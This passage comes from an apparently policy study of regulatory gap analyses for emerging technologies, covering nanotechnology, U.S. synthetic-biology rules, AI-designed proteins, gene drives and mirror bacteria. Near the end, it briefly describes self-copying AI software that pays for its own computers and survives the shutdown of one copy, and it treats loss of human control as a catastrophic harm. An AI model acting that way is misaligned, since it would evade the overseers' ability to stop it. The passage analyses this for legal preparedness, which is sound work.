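The 2016 reviewers were less thorough about this generation of materials. Ricardo Energy & Environment sorted advanced materials into nine categories and checked each against EU law. For "active materials", which are not confined to the nanoscale, the entry in the table of legal issues is "None". The reviewers called the analysis preliminary and said that nobody could yet identify the risks of such materials, except for nanomaterials. They had established which legal definitions an active material would fall under, but Cardiff's second criterion, whether the thresholds in those laws would work, is much harder to apply when nobody knows what the hazard is. Newer early-warning schemes for advanced materials try to reduce this difficulty.

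### Self-replicating machines

The other omission was deliberate. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines small enough to build almost anything atom by atom. If assemblers could also build copies of themselves, a runaway population might consume everything around it and leave the planet covered in "grey goo". By the early 2000s this was the best-known fear about nanotechnology.

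In an annex to their 2004 report, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering said they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no interest in developing them from mainstream scientists or industry. They advised regulators to concentrate on more pressing matters. Three years later, Nordmann proposed a similar test, which was to check whether a vision has any real research behind it.

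The Cardiff team took the same approach. Its literature review describes the fears about nanotechnology as ranging "from the fantastic to the genuine", discusses grey goo as one of the fantastic ones, and then turns to risks to the lungs and skin. Davies was writing about the distant future, but he also thought the fear of grey goo was almost certainly unfounded, because a replicating device would need the right surroundings and the right "food" and was very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

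Leaving out grey goo has been the right decision so far. Researchers have made DNA structures that can assemble copies of themselves, but only when supplied with ready-made parts and cycles of heat and ultraviolet light. No machine can copy itself from whatever materials it finds around it. If the Cardiff team had spent a third of its time on grey goo, it might have checked forty laws instead of sixty and gained nothing in return. The decision also seems well reasoned, because the Royal Society had looked for evidence before dismissing the idea.

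Judging fears by their strangeness alone would have worked less well than Nordmann's test. The Cardiff literature review also describes as fantastic the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear that super-intelligent machines could dominate humanity. Davies, too, mentioned machines many times more intelligent than people, and made clear that he was not proposing oversight for them. In 2006 the fear of such machines and the fear of assemblers seemed to belong together, but Nordmann's test now separates them, because research on advanced AI is heavily funded and assemblers have nothing comparable.

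Critics also disputed the boundary the 2004 report drew around nanotechnology. ETC Group (2004), a Canadian campaign organisation that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology, complained that the report treated nanotechnology and genetic modification as separate sciences and so could dismiss self-replication as irrelevant, when researchers were already combining the two fields to make hybrid materials and living organisms. The campaigners had a point, because bacteria, unlike metal and plastic machines, already reproduce, and a scientist who engineers one does not have to invent self-replication. In 2009 Davies cited a team at Arizona State University that had used a living cell's copying machinery to reproduce a DNA nanostructure it had designed. He expected the distinction between nanotechnology and synthetic biology to disappear, and he doubted that the rules for genetically modified crops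 would be a good model for regulating whatever replaced it.

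## Synthetic biology: a review confined to near-term products

Davies doubted that the rules for genetically modified crops would suit whatever followed nanotechnology. American officials were already applying those rules to synthetic biology, a loose name for techniques that let scientists make larger, faster and more precise genetic changes than before. In older genetic engineering, scientists usually copied a gene from one organism into another. They can now have long pieces of DNA made from chemicals and combine dozens of genes so that they work together.

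In *Synthetic Biology and the U.S. Biotechnology Regulatory System*, Carter, Rodemeyer and colleagues (2014) examined whether American law was ready for organisms made with synthetic biology. They considered only products they expected soon, which excluded proteins unlike any in nature. Researchers now design such proteins with AI, so the review is a good test of what a legal gap analysis misses when it covers only near-term products.

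### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered microbes and plants for use outdoors, and the American government had to decide whether these products needed their own law. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which was in effect an early gap analysis. The Office decided that no new law was needed because existing statutes "seem adequate", and it promised to watch for deficiencies as the field developed.

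Three agencies divided the work. The Food and Drug Administration covered food and medicines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered pesticides and most industrial microbes, which it regulates as new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The Department of Agriculture covered plants, using its authority over plant pests (organisms that injure plants).

According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle of the Framework is that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics and risks, not by the process that made it. The Department of Agriculture's rules never quite fitted that principle. From 1987 it presumed that an engineered plant was a pest if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. Most developers did, because the usual way to insert a new gene into a crop was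 with a tumour-causing soil bacterium. The rule therefore covered nearly every engineered plant, but only because that technique was popular. Like the 70-kilogram threshold in the drone example, the use of a plant pest was a fair proxy when the drafters chose it.

### How the review worked

The review came from the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose scientists had announced the first cell with a fully synthetic genome in 2010. Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman of the institute wrote it with Michael Rodemeyer, who taught at the University of Virginia, and Michele Garfinkel of EMBO, a European organisation of life scientists. The US Department of Energy paid for most of the two-year project.

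The team asked whether synthetic biology would create problems that older genetic engineering had not, and it concentrated on organisms meant for use outdoors. It did not ask whether American regulation of biotechnology was any good, because people had been arguing about that for decades.

The researchers began by interviewing federal regulators about how they applied the law and what trouble they expected. They then commissioned outside lawyers to work through four hypothetical cases:

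- a plant with heavily modified chloroplasts, grown to make fuel alcohol
- microbes that make chemicals in a closed factory or clean up pollution outdoors
- algae that produce biofuel
- microbes used as drugs or cosmetics

Together, the cases involved all three agencies and let the lawyers test the statutes against products that nobody yet sold. Gary Marchant later developed his paper on the algae case into a law article, *The Living Regulatory Challenges of Synthetic Biology*.

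In January 2012 the lawyers and officials met for two days in Maryland to discuss the four papers. The team wrote up the problems from the discussion and took them to a larger workshop in Washington that August, which also included industry, campaign groups and amateur biologists. Afterwards the team contacted many of the participants to clarify their views and looked for people who had not been included, such as specialists in ordinary crop biotechnology.

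The consultation was wide, but many of the people consulted ran the existing system or worked with it every day. The institute also had an interest in the subject through its founder, Craig Venter, who had co-founded Synthetic Genomics, a company developing algae for fuel. The acknowledgements list a contributor from that company. This may help explain why algae feature so heavily in the review, although biofuel was widely fashionable at the time.

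Carter and colleagues expected near-term products to be incremental changes from earlier ones, and concluded that the agencies could deal with most of the concerns those products raised. They found two main problems and offered options for each without choosing among them.

### Engineered plants that nobody had to review

The Department of Agriculture's trigger misses plants engineered without a plant pest. In January 2012 the biofuel company Ceres told the department about a switchgrass it had engineered to grow larger and yield more sugar. Ceres had inserted the genes with a gene gun, a device that fires DNA-coated particles into plant cells, and none of the DNA came from a pest. The department replied that its rules did not apply. No other agency had to review the plant either, although switchgrass is a native perennial over much of the country and might be harder to control than maize.

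The department had published 17 such enquiries between July 2011 and March 2013, and in about half of them it said it had no authority. This also affected other agencies. The Food and Drug Administration relied on the department to supervise early field trials of plants that make medicines, because its powers usually begin only around clinical or preclinical studies. EPA usually got involved with pesticide-producing plants only when a developer wanted to plant more than 10 acres.

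University scientists had the opposite problem. National Institutes of Health guidelines forbade them to plant an engineered organism outdoors unless a federal agency with authority over the trial approved it. If no agency had authority, nobody could approve the trial. A hobbyist without federal funding could plant the same organism freely.

Some people thought the department should leave these plants unregulated. By August 2013 it had cleared 95 engineered crops for unrestricted planting, and it had never refused one for being more of a pest than the ordinary crop. Critics of regulation saw this record as evidence that the reviews were no longer needed. But most of those crops were domesticated plants such as maize and soya, so the record is weaker evidence about fast-growing grasses bred for fuel.

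This finding shows little foresight, because the department had described the same gap when it proposed new rules in 2008, and developers were already using it by 2014. The finding therefore gave no advance warning that plants would escape review. Nobody appears to have established that an unreviewed plant has harmed the environment.

Still, the finding lasted well, because any technique that avoided plant pests would have the same legal effect as the gene gun. CRISPR, a method of editing genes at chosen points, was then only just reaching plant laboratories. In April 2016 the department told a Pennsylvania scientist that a mushroom he had edited with CRISPR to resist browning fell outside its rules. A reader of the 2014 review could have predicted that answer without knowing about CRISPR.

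### The repair that a court undid

The review offered four ways to deal with the plants. The department could rely on voluntary reviews, use its separate powers over noxious weeds, or ask Congress for new powers. The fourth option was for EPA to take over. Weed law looked promising because it covers damage to natural resources, public health and the environment, while pest law covers only injury to plants.

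The department had been trying the weed option for years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). Officials announced in 2004 that they would revisit the rules. Their 2008 proposal drew more than 88,000 comments, and they withdrew it in 2015. They made another proposal in January 2017, warning that some harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation". It received only 203 comments, but they withdrew it later that year.

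A different rule, issued in May 2020, replaced the plant-pest trigger with one based on a plant's new trait and how that trait worked. Developers could no longer avoid the rules by using a gene gun. But the department exempted plants that conventional breeders could have produced and those it had already cleared under the old system, and it did not use its authority over weeds. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered plants would now escape oversight. The rule had replaced an accidental gap with a deliberate exemption that the department at least had to defend.

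Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 the court struck the rule down. The judge held that the department had to explain why it was ignoring a problem it had described in 2017, though he did not think the law obliged it to use its weed powers. He also faulted the exemption for conventional breeding. The department had defended it with a 1989 report and had not addressed a 2002 study by the National Academy of Sciences, which rejected the assumption that all conventionally bred crops carry acceptable risks.

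The judge had criticised officials for neglecting plants that escape review, but his order restored the old trigger that let them escape. The department's plant health agency, APHIS, soon restarted its "Am I Regulated" enquiries. It also encouraged developers to withdraw pending permit applications and resubmit them without any genetic constructs that the old definition did not cover. APHIS (2024) confirmed that permits and decisions issued before the ruling remained valid.

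Officials now seem more interested in reducing regulation than in closing the gap. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (May 2026) asked the public whether the department should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones. It said that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of pest risks. Dropping the distinction would eliminate both the trigger problem and the special review that the trigger was meant to start.

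A narrower change is also under way. *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that a rule exempting products that EPA already regulates or that the department has already cleared went to the White House for review in June. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell has since listed it as a proposed rule. Meanwhile, the old procedure is still in use, and in November 2026 the department invited comments on a seed company's petition to free an insect-resistant maize from the rules (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). Twelve years after the review, developers can still stay outside the department's oversight by not using plant pests.

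A broader reading of the old rules might have prevented this. The rules also cover organisms whose classification is "unknown", and in 1986 a department lawyer told Congress that this could include new engineered organisms. Under that reading, developers would have had to show that their plants were not pests. The department later read the rules more narrowly, so the apparent gap is partly a result of its interpretation.

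### The expected flood of microbes

The review's other main finding concerned EPA, which regulates "intergeneric" microbes. These combine genetic material from different genera, or groups of closely related species. A developer needs EPA's approval before testing one outdoors and must notify the agency before using one commercially.

EPA had little experience assessing microbes. Since 1998 it had assessed about 75, from 44 commercial notices and 30 applications for outdoor tests. It had approved only one for commercial use in the open environment, a bacterium that helps alfalfa take nitrogen from the air. Carter and colleagues expected far more applications, because a company developing algae for fuel might want to test hundreds of variants, and each would need its own application. A company with 200 variants would file more than six times as many test applications as EPA had received since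 1998. There were already signs of growth, with 7 test applications in 2013 compared with 23 from 1998 to 2012.

The reviewers also worried that EPA's powers might be too weak. If the agency did not act within 90 days of a commercial notice, the company could go ahead. Some lawyers argued that EPA could compel a company to supply more data only after finding that the microbe might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts of it might reach people or the environment. That finding is difficult to make about an unfamiliar organism without the data. Companies usually cooperated and agreed to "stop the clock" while they ran more tests, but no court had ruled on what EPA could require of them.

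Congress largely fixed the legal weakness by passing the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act in June 2016. EPA must now reach a decision about the risk of each new chemical, including each new microbe, before a company can start commercial production. It can also order tests when it lacks the information to decide. The review had suggested strengthening the statute in this way, but it probably had little influence. Legislators were responding to long-standing complaints about industrial chemicals, and an earlier version of the bill was already in the Senate when the review came out.

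The flood was smaller than expected. The serial numbers on later commercial notices suggest that a few dozen were filed in the busier years, up from an earlier rate of about three a year. But many of these covered yeasts and other microbes that stay in closed tanks, and applications for outdoor tests seem to have remained rare. Fuel from algae never became a commercial success. Oil prices fell sharply from the middle of 2014, and by early 2023 ExxonMobil had stopped funding its long-running algae research.

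The reviewers were right that the EPA office lacked capacity, but wrong about what would expose the shortage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that EPA usually missed its deadline for reviewing new chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning.

The two findings fared differently because they rested on different kinds of evidence. Anyone could confirm the problem with plants by comparing the trigger with a plant made by gene gun. The problem with microbes depended on how many products companies would submit, which in turn depended on the price of oil and the progress of algae research. A gap analysis has no special advantage in predicting either.

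A less prominent part of the review came closer to what happened outdoors. It listed three further issues to revisit periodically, including whether "intergeneric" was too narrow a category. Since 2019 the American company Pivot Bio has sold maize growers bacteria that supply nitrogen to the crop, and farmers have used them on millions of acres. Its scientists edited the bacteria's own genes and added none from another genus, so the microbes fall outside EPA's definition. The reviewers were only partly right, because they had flagged this definition with synthetic genes in mind rather than rearranged natural ones.

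### Proteins that do not exist in nature

Carter and colleagues' main exclusion was newly designed genes. Scientists could make almost any gene from chemicals, they wrote, but could not yet "design functional proteins that do not exist in nature". They expected products to consist mostly of natural sequences for the near future, so they reviewed only those products. They added that designing new genes might become possible "in the decades to come", and that the regulatory system would then have to adapt.

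Taken literally, the statement was already wrong. In 2003 researchers at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape never seen in nature, though it did nothing useful. In 2008 the same laboratory and its collaborators reported artificial enzymes, built on the frameworks of natural proteins, for reactions that no known natural enzyme catalyzes. The closest counterexample came in 2011, when Princeton chemists found that some proteins from a library of artificial sequences could keep bacteria alive after researchers deleted genes the bacteria needed to grow.

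The statement was still a fair description of ordinary practice. The experiments were difficult and were done by specialist laboratories, the artificial enzymes were mostly weak, and a company could not have planned a product around the methods. The reviewers' mistake was to say "not yet" about something that had been done, though rarely and with difficulty.

They also overestimated the wait for designed proteins and genomes. AI made protein design routine in about 2022 and 2023. In January 2023 researchers reported that a language model trained on protein sequences had generated working antibacterial enzymes, some of them only distantly related to any known protein. The University of Washington team published an AI system for designing new protein structures that July, and its leader, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. In September 2025 scientists at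 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced working viruses with whole genomes generated by an AI model. These viruses infect only bacteria. The review had set aside designed proteins about nine years before they became routine, and designed genomes eleven years before the first ones worked.

Under the scoring rules, this is an exclusion rather than a miss, because the reviewers named the capability and explained why they left it out. But their reason was a forecast, since a reviewer limited to near-term products has to guess what is near, and any error in that guess becomes an error in the review. The review also relied on the people who know present systems best, which is one of the sources of bias described earlier.

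### What the law assumed about new genes

The exclusion postponed legal work that would not have been difficult. Suppose a company uses a computer to design a gene that makes a plant or microbe tolerate drought, and the gene matches nothing in any organism. The rules differ considerably in how they apply to such a gene.

| Law | Trigger | Result for the designed gene |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture's plant rules | A plant pest as donor, recipient or carrier of the gene | The gene has no donor, so the plant escapes if the developer uses a gene gun and officials have no other reason to suspect a pest |
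| EPA's microbe rule | Genetic material "isolated from organisms" of different genera | The wording is doubtful, but EPA treats the gene as foreign and reviews the microbe |
| Medicines law | Intended use as a drug | The usual approval process applies |

The plant rules fail because they assume that every gene came from some organism. Their trigger depends on a donor organism, which a designed gene does not have, so a designed gene is a new kind of capability by the test applied to drones.

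The text of EPA's rule contains the same assumption, but by 2012 the agency had addressed it by explaining on its website that a synthetic gene counts as foreign unless it is identical to one found in the microbe's own genus. A gene that exists nowhere in nature plainly counts as foreign under that reading. Carter and colleagues reported this interpretation and thought a court would probably defer to it. In 2019, however, the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which judges must accept an agency's reading of its own rules, so deference is now less certain and amending the rule would be safer.

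In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein particle. Medicines law did not have to change, and regulators could assess the vaccine as they would any other. Because the law applies to the finished product and its purpose, it covered a capability that its drafters had not imagined, as it had with the nanoparticles in messenger RNA vaccines.

The review did not cover rules against misuse, although Garfinkel and Friedman had helped write a 2007 report on that subject. Some of these rules depend on resemblance to known dangers. Since 2010 the American government has asked companies that sell synthetic DNA to check whether orders resemble the sequences of listed pathogens and toxins. The guidance rested on the assumption that a protein that acts like a known toxin will also have a similar sequence, which was reasonable while designers mostly borrowed from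 nature. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants could act like known toxins without having similar sequences, and that suppliers of checking software had already improved their products in response.

Officials could define the danger by what a protein does, but predicting what an unfamiliar protein does is harder than comparing it with a list. The American criminal law on biological weapons avoids both problems. It covers toxins "whatever their origin and method of production", including synthetic molecules, so it applies to designed toxins as well as natural ones. But it depends on a person's purpose, so, like the endangerment offence in the drone example, it does not cover a careful company that makes something harmful by mistake.

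### Rodemeyer's review of first-generation products

Rodemeyer had reviewed the field on his own five years earlier. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Synthetic Biology* (2009) announced his report, *New Life, Old Bottles*, whose subtitle limited it to "first-generation products". He concluded that existing rules might deal adequately with early applications but further advances would challenge the government much more. According to the press release published by Science Codex, he was most confident about organisms that stay inside laboratories and factories.

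The 2014 review reached much the same conclusion about a later set of products. Both reviews found the near term mostly manageable and left the harder problems for later. Together they covered the period well, but neither gave the government a list of the rules that would fail when scientists stopped copying nature.

Although Rodemeyer considered only near-term products, he found a gap that mattered later. The 2014 review cites him on whether "intergeneric" covered genes made from chemicals. He raised the question because a definition used the word "isolated", and chemists were already making genes. That was more than a decade before AI-designed genes became common, and EPA's answer now brings those within its rules as well.

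Reviews with short horizons can still work if governments repeat them often enough. In 2017 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine looked five to ten years ahead and warned, as Carter and colleagues had, that the number and variety of new products might overwhelm regulators. By then other reviewers had tried to look further ahead, to gene drives, genetic changes that spread themselves through wild populations.

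## Gene drives and mirror bacteria: reviews made before the thing existed

In July 2014, Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and nine colleagues published *Regulating Gene Drives* in *Science*. The Venter Institute's review from the same year covered near-term products, but this paper analysed the law for a technology that nobody had yet built. Ten years later, a different group warned in the same journal about mirror bacteria, which still do not exist.

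### How a gene drive spreads

An animal that reproduces sexually has two copies of most genes and passes one, at random, to each of its offspring, so a version of a gene found in only one copy reaches about half of them. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that more than half the offspring inherit. In the kind Oye and colleagues discussed, the drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The parent then has two copies of the drive and passes one to nearly all its offspring.

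Suppose a drive makes up 1 per cent of the copies of some gene in a large mosquito population that mates at random. An ordinary gene that did not affect survival would stay at about 1 per cent. With a perfect drive, an egg or sperm lacks it only if both of the parent's copies lacked it. If q is the share of copies without the drive, the share one generation later is q × q. This share falls from 0.99 to 0.98, then to 0.96, and is about 0.006 after nine generations.

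| Generation | Ordinary gene | Perfect gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 9 | 1% | 99% |

A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. An ordinary gene that leaves its carriers with 20 per cent fewer offspring loses about a fifth of its share in each generation and slowly disappears. A rare drive with the same effect doubles its share by copying itself and then loses a fifth, so its share still grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per generation. Scientists could use this to spread infertility through a pest. They could also alter mosquitoes so that they no longer transmit malaria. MIT News' *3 Questions* used the malaria example to introduce an interview with Oye.

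Wild populations do not mix this freely, and mutations can disable the altered gene. Oye and colleagues expected a drive to take dozens of generations to spread unless somebody released very large numbers of carriers. For some insects, that could still take a year or less. Even nine human generations would take more than two centuries, so they ruled out gene drives as a way of altering people.

### The review of 2014

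The biologist Austin Burt had proposed drives of this kind in 2003, but researchers struggled to make them cut the right piece of DNA until CRISPR made targeting much easier. In a technical paper published on the same day as the legal one, four of Oye's co-authors, including Kevin Esvelt and George Church of Harvard, described how a CRISPR-based drive might work.

The group began its legal analysis with American rules on animals. The Food and Drug Administration treated engineered DNA in an animal as a veterinary medicine, so a developer had to show that it was safe for the animal and effective for its intended use. DNA intended to rid an island of invasive mice could hardly meet the safety requirement. It was also unclear how the guidance applied to insects, and the powers of the Department of Agriculture and the EPA overlapped.

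The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on modified organisms that cross borders, covered gene drives but set no standards for assessing their effects or estimating damage. Neither the United States nor Canada had ratified it. Countries had agreed in 2010 to work out rules on liability but had not yet done so.

Security law had a different fault. American policy on dangerous research, export controls and the rules on handling pathogens all relied on lists of organisms and toxins, and a gene drive in a mosquito involves nothing on those lists. The Biological Weapons Convention is much broader, but the national rules implementing it mostly relied on lists too.

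Oye and colleagues wanted regulators to replace the lists with a test of function, which would cover anything that could disable a biological component whose loss would harm people or another species of interest. A drive that made a wild species infertile would meet the test, while one that could spread only among laboratory animals would not. Each proposed drive would have gone to whichever agency had the right expertise. They also recommended safeguards, such as building a second drive that could overwrite the first, holding early trials where the target species does not live, and having mixed teams of experts invent scenarios of misuse.

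In March 2015, eight months later, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California San Diego reported a CRISPR-based drive in fruit flies. They relied on physical barriers to contain the flies. That July, 26 researchers from every major group known to be working on gene drives, including Bier and Esvelt, called on colleagues to use several kinds of confinement at once.

The review came eight months before the capability existed. More than twelve years after the review, nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild, so the lead time for the hazard is still growing. Under the scoring rules, the warnings about ecosystems count as false alarms for now, but many people acted on them, so the absence of harm is weak evidence about whether they were right.

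The group did misjudge one limit. It wrote that drives could not alter virus populations, because viruses do not reproduce sexually. But in 2020, researchers in California reported a drive that spread between herpesviruses infecting the same cell.

### What became of the gaps

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Gene Drives on the Horizon* in June 2016. Their committee found considerable gaps in knowledge about effects on other species and wanted a separate assessment for each proposed use. It also examined the environmental reviews that American law already required. Bonsall told a committee of the British Parliament that the report had concluded those reviews could not properly capture the risks of gene drives (*Written evidence submitted by Professor Michael Bonsall*). This added a gap to the 2014 list by Oye and colleagues, who had concentrated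 on who had authority and what triggered it.

In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration resolved part of the confusion over insects. It gave EPA responsibility for regulating mosquitoes meant to reduce a mosquito population and kept responsibility for those meant to prevent disease. The veterinary medicine test still applies to mammals.

Countries took longer to agree on international rules. In November 2018 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention decided that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers a release, and that specific guidance might be useful, according to IP-Watch (2018). The Scientist reported that some read the decision as permission to proceed and others as a serious restriction. In *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* (2020), the European Food Safety Authority reviewed whether its own guidance was adequate for gene-drive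 insects and found it a sound basis but insufficient as it stood.

An expert group then drafted international guidance that focuses on mosquitoes. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the guidance as additional and voluntary. Governments welcomed it in Cali later that year, according to the Gene Drive Network, which supports gene drive research. The treaty therefore gained something like the standard that Oye's group had noticed was missing ten years earlier.

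Governments still disagree about how to look for the next such technology. In *Discussions inch forward on synthetic biology assessment*, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026) describe talks over a new expert group on synthetic biology at a meeting in Nairobi that began in late July. The group would have reviewed the Convention on Biological Diversity's method of horizon scanning, and one of its possible first subjects was AI and computational biology. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed the group, and Argentina objected to creating new obligations. Sirinathsinghji and Lim write for Third World Network, which campaigns for stricter assessment. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that governments adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing modified organisms at their October conference.

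In July 2026, the American government adopted a policy on high-risk biology that bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, whether or not the agent is on a list (United States Government, 2026). This looks like the function-based test that Oye and colleagues wanted, but it may not cover gene drives. The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of either. A mosquito is not a microorganism, and inheriting a gene is not an infection in the ordinary sense. The definition also includes "other transmissible compositions of biological matter", so a lawyer could argue that it covers gene drives. The policy leaves the separate rules on listed pathogens and on exports unchanged.

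| Gap named in 2014 | Later change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary medicine rules ask whether the DNA is safe for the animal | None for mammals | Open |
| Nobody knows which American agency covers insects | Guidance of 2017 | Closed for mosquitoes |
| The Cartagena Protocol sets no standard for assessing gene drives | Voluntary guidance of 2024 | Partly closed |
| No rules on liability for damage across borders | An agreement in force since 2018 leaves most of the detail to national law | Largely open |
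| Security rules depend on lists | American funding policy of 2026 | Open for exports and pathogen handling, doubtful for funding |

Researchers acknowledge the gap in liability. *Taking stock* (2024), which measures gene-drive research against principles agreed in 2017, says that plans for redress and for monitoring after a release still need work. It also says it is unclear whether some drives need regional or international oversight. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* (2020) found that the biodiversity convention and the World Health Organization (WHO) approach the same mosquito differently, a problem Oye's group had not raised. The convention is mainly concerned with protecting wild species, and the WHO with preventing disease.

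Some developers think the long debate has itself done harm. In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, Lanzaro and Kormos (2025) complain that permission for small field trials has stalled because people treat a confined trial as if it were a full release. They have an interest in the answer because they work on gene drive mosquitoes, but the distinction is fair. Think Global Health reports that Burkina Faso suspended the malaria project Target Malaria in August 2025 after a small release of modified mosquitoes that contained no gene drive. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a delay could mean many more deaths if the technology works. However, the 2014 review did not ask for a halt, and it recommended the kind of contained field trials that Lanzaro and Kormos want. In June 2026 the Gene Drive Network (2026) was still calling gene drives a "potential future use" and asking for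 help so that countries could apply existing guidance.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules and hope to use them in medicines. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

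In December 2024 Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might spread and harm people, animals and plants. Immune systems and predators have adapted to molecules of the usual handedness, and most medicines target such molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape all three. Adamala had once been working towards a mirror cell herself, but she and her colleagues recommended that laboratories not try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real.

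*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. If so, the warning came at least a decade ahead, but it was mainly a scientific assessment, and most of the legal work came later. Existing law has obvious gaps. Rules based on lists of known pathogens do not cover an organism that nobody has made. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents whatever their origin, but its prohibition depends on purpose, so it would not prevent a scientist from making a mirror bacterium out of curiosity.

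RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that governments cannot use their normal approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear. Once one laboratory had a living mirror organism, the knowledge needed to reproduce it could spread quickly, and nobody could contain it.

The American policy of July 2026 adopts part of this advice. A footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy cannot stop a privately funded laboratory that takes no federal money. Doing that would require a statute. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, though the White House is to set up a group to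 monitor the use of AI in biology.

Huxiu's *Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), a Chinese report, says that no government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026. It also describes scientists as divided over a ban at this stage. They disagree partly about where research should stop. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) quotes John Glass, a biologist at the Venter Institute, saying that "pretty much everyone" opposes making the organisms. But mirror molecules have uses, and work on them could bring a mirror cell closer even if nobody intends to build one.

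The footnote is easy to apply because a scientist knows whether a project aims to create a mirror organism, but the rest of the policy is vaguer. Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Some 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Rules that define danger by its consequences can cover things nobody has listed, but researchers find it harder to tell in advance whether they are breaking such rules.

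### Why these reviews were possible, and whether AI is similar

Both groups could describe how the technology would work before it existed. Anyone who understood that a gene drive copies itself could do the calculation above, and chemists have known about mirror-image molecules since the nineteenth century. The lawyers and policy specialists could therefore work without a finished product, as the Law Commissions did before driverless cars were on sale.

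The authors also included people who were building the technology or could have built it. They knew which obstacles had recently been overcome, so they could judge which prospects were realistic. The Venter Institute's team also relied on experts, but it excluded designed proteins because it expected them to take decades. Builders may play down dangers to protect their work, but Adamala and Esvelt emphasized them, and Oye's group included specialists in policy and ecology as well as the inventors.

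Finally, the hazard followed from the mechanism in both cases. A gene drive is meant to spread, so a release can be expected to cross borders. The mirror-image molecules that would make mirror bacteria unusual would also make them dangerous. The extent of the damage is less certain, and a gene drive's effect on a food web is still largely an open research question.

AI developers are easy to identify, and they know more than anyone else about their next models, although outsiders depend on them to share that knowledge. But they know less about what they are making than Esvelt knew about gene drives, because training can produce abilities that nobody planned, as it did with GPT-3.

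Some capabilities can be described clearly before they exist. One example is software that copies itself on to other computers and earns the money to pay for them. From that description, a lawyer can work out that an order to switch off one copy would leave the rest running, and that a duty on "the operator" might apply to nobody. The hazard follows from the mechanism almost as directly as it does for a gene drive. Reviewers can put such a capability into a scenario, as Australian researchers did in 2025. The phrase "a much more capable model" describes no mechanism they could analyse in this way, and what such a model did would also depend on its instructions and safeguards.

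For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts about measures against harms including cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are known hazards that AI could make worse, so reviewers can start from existing accounts of how each does damage. Experts can describe loss of control as an outcome, but they disagree about how it would happen. Legal reviewers could still ask who would have to report it and who could order a shutdown. They would find it much harder to specify a technical safeguard as precise as the second gene drive that Oye and colleagues wanted scientists to build before releasing the first.

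## AI law reviews written before AI agents

Reviewers of gene drives and mirror bacteria could describe exactly what they were reviewing. Lawyers who reviewed AI in the late 2010s mostly looked at programs that did one job, such as reading X-rays or steering a car.

### Fifty gaps in American law

Gutierrez found his fifty American gaps in other scholars' articles rather than in statutes. He searched four academic databases and narrowed 5,240 articles to 241, dated from 1976 to February 2018. He classified each gap using categories adapted from Bennett Moses and from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. His percentages work out to 6 new gaps, 10 obsolete rules, 13 problems of targeting and 21 of uncertainty.

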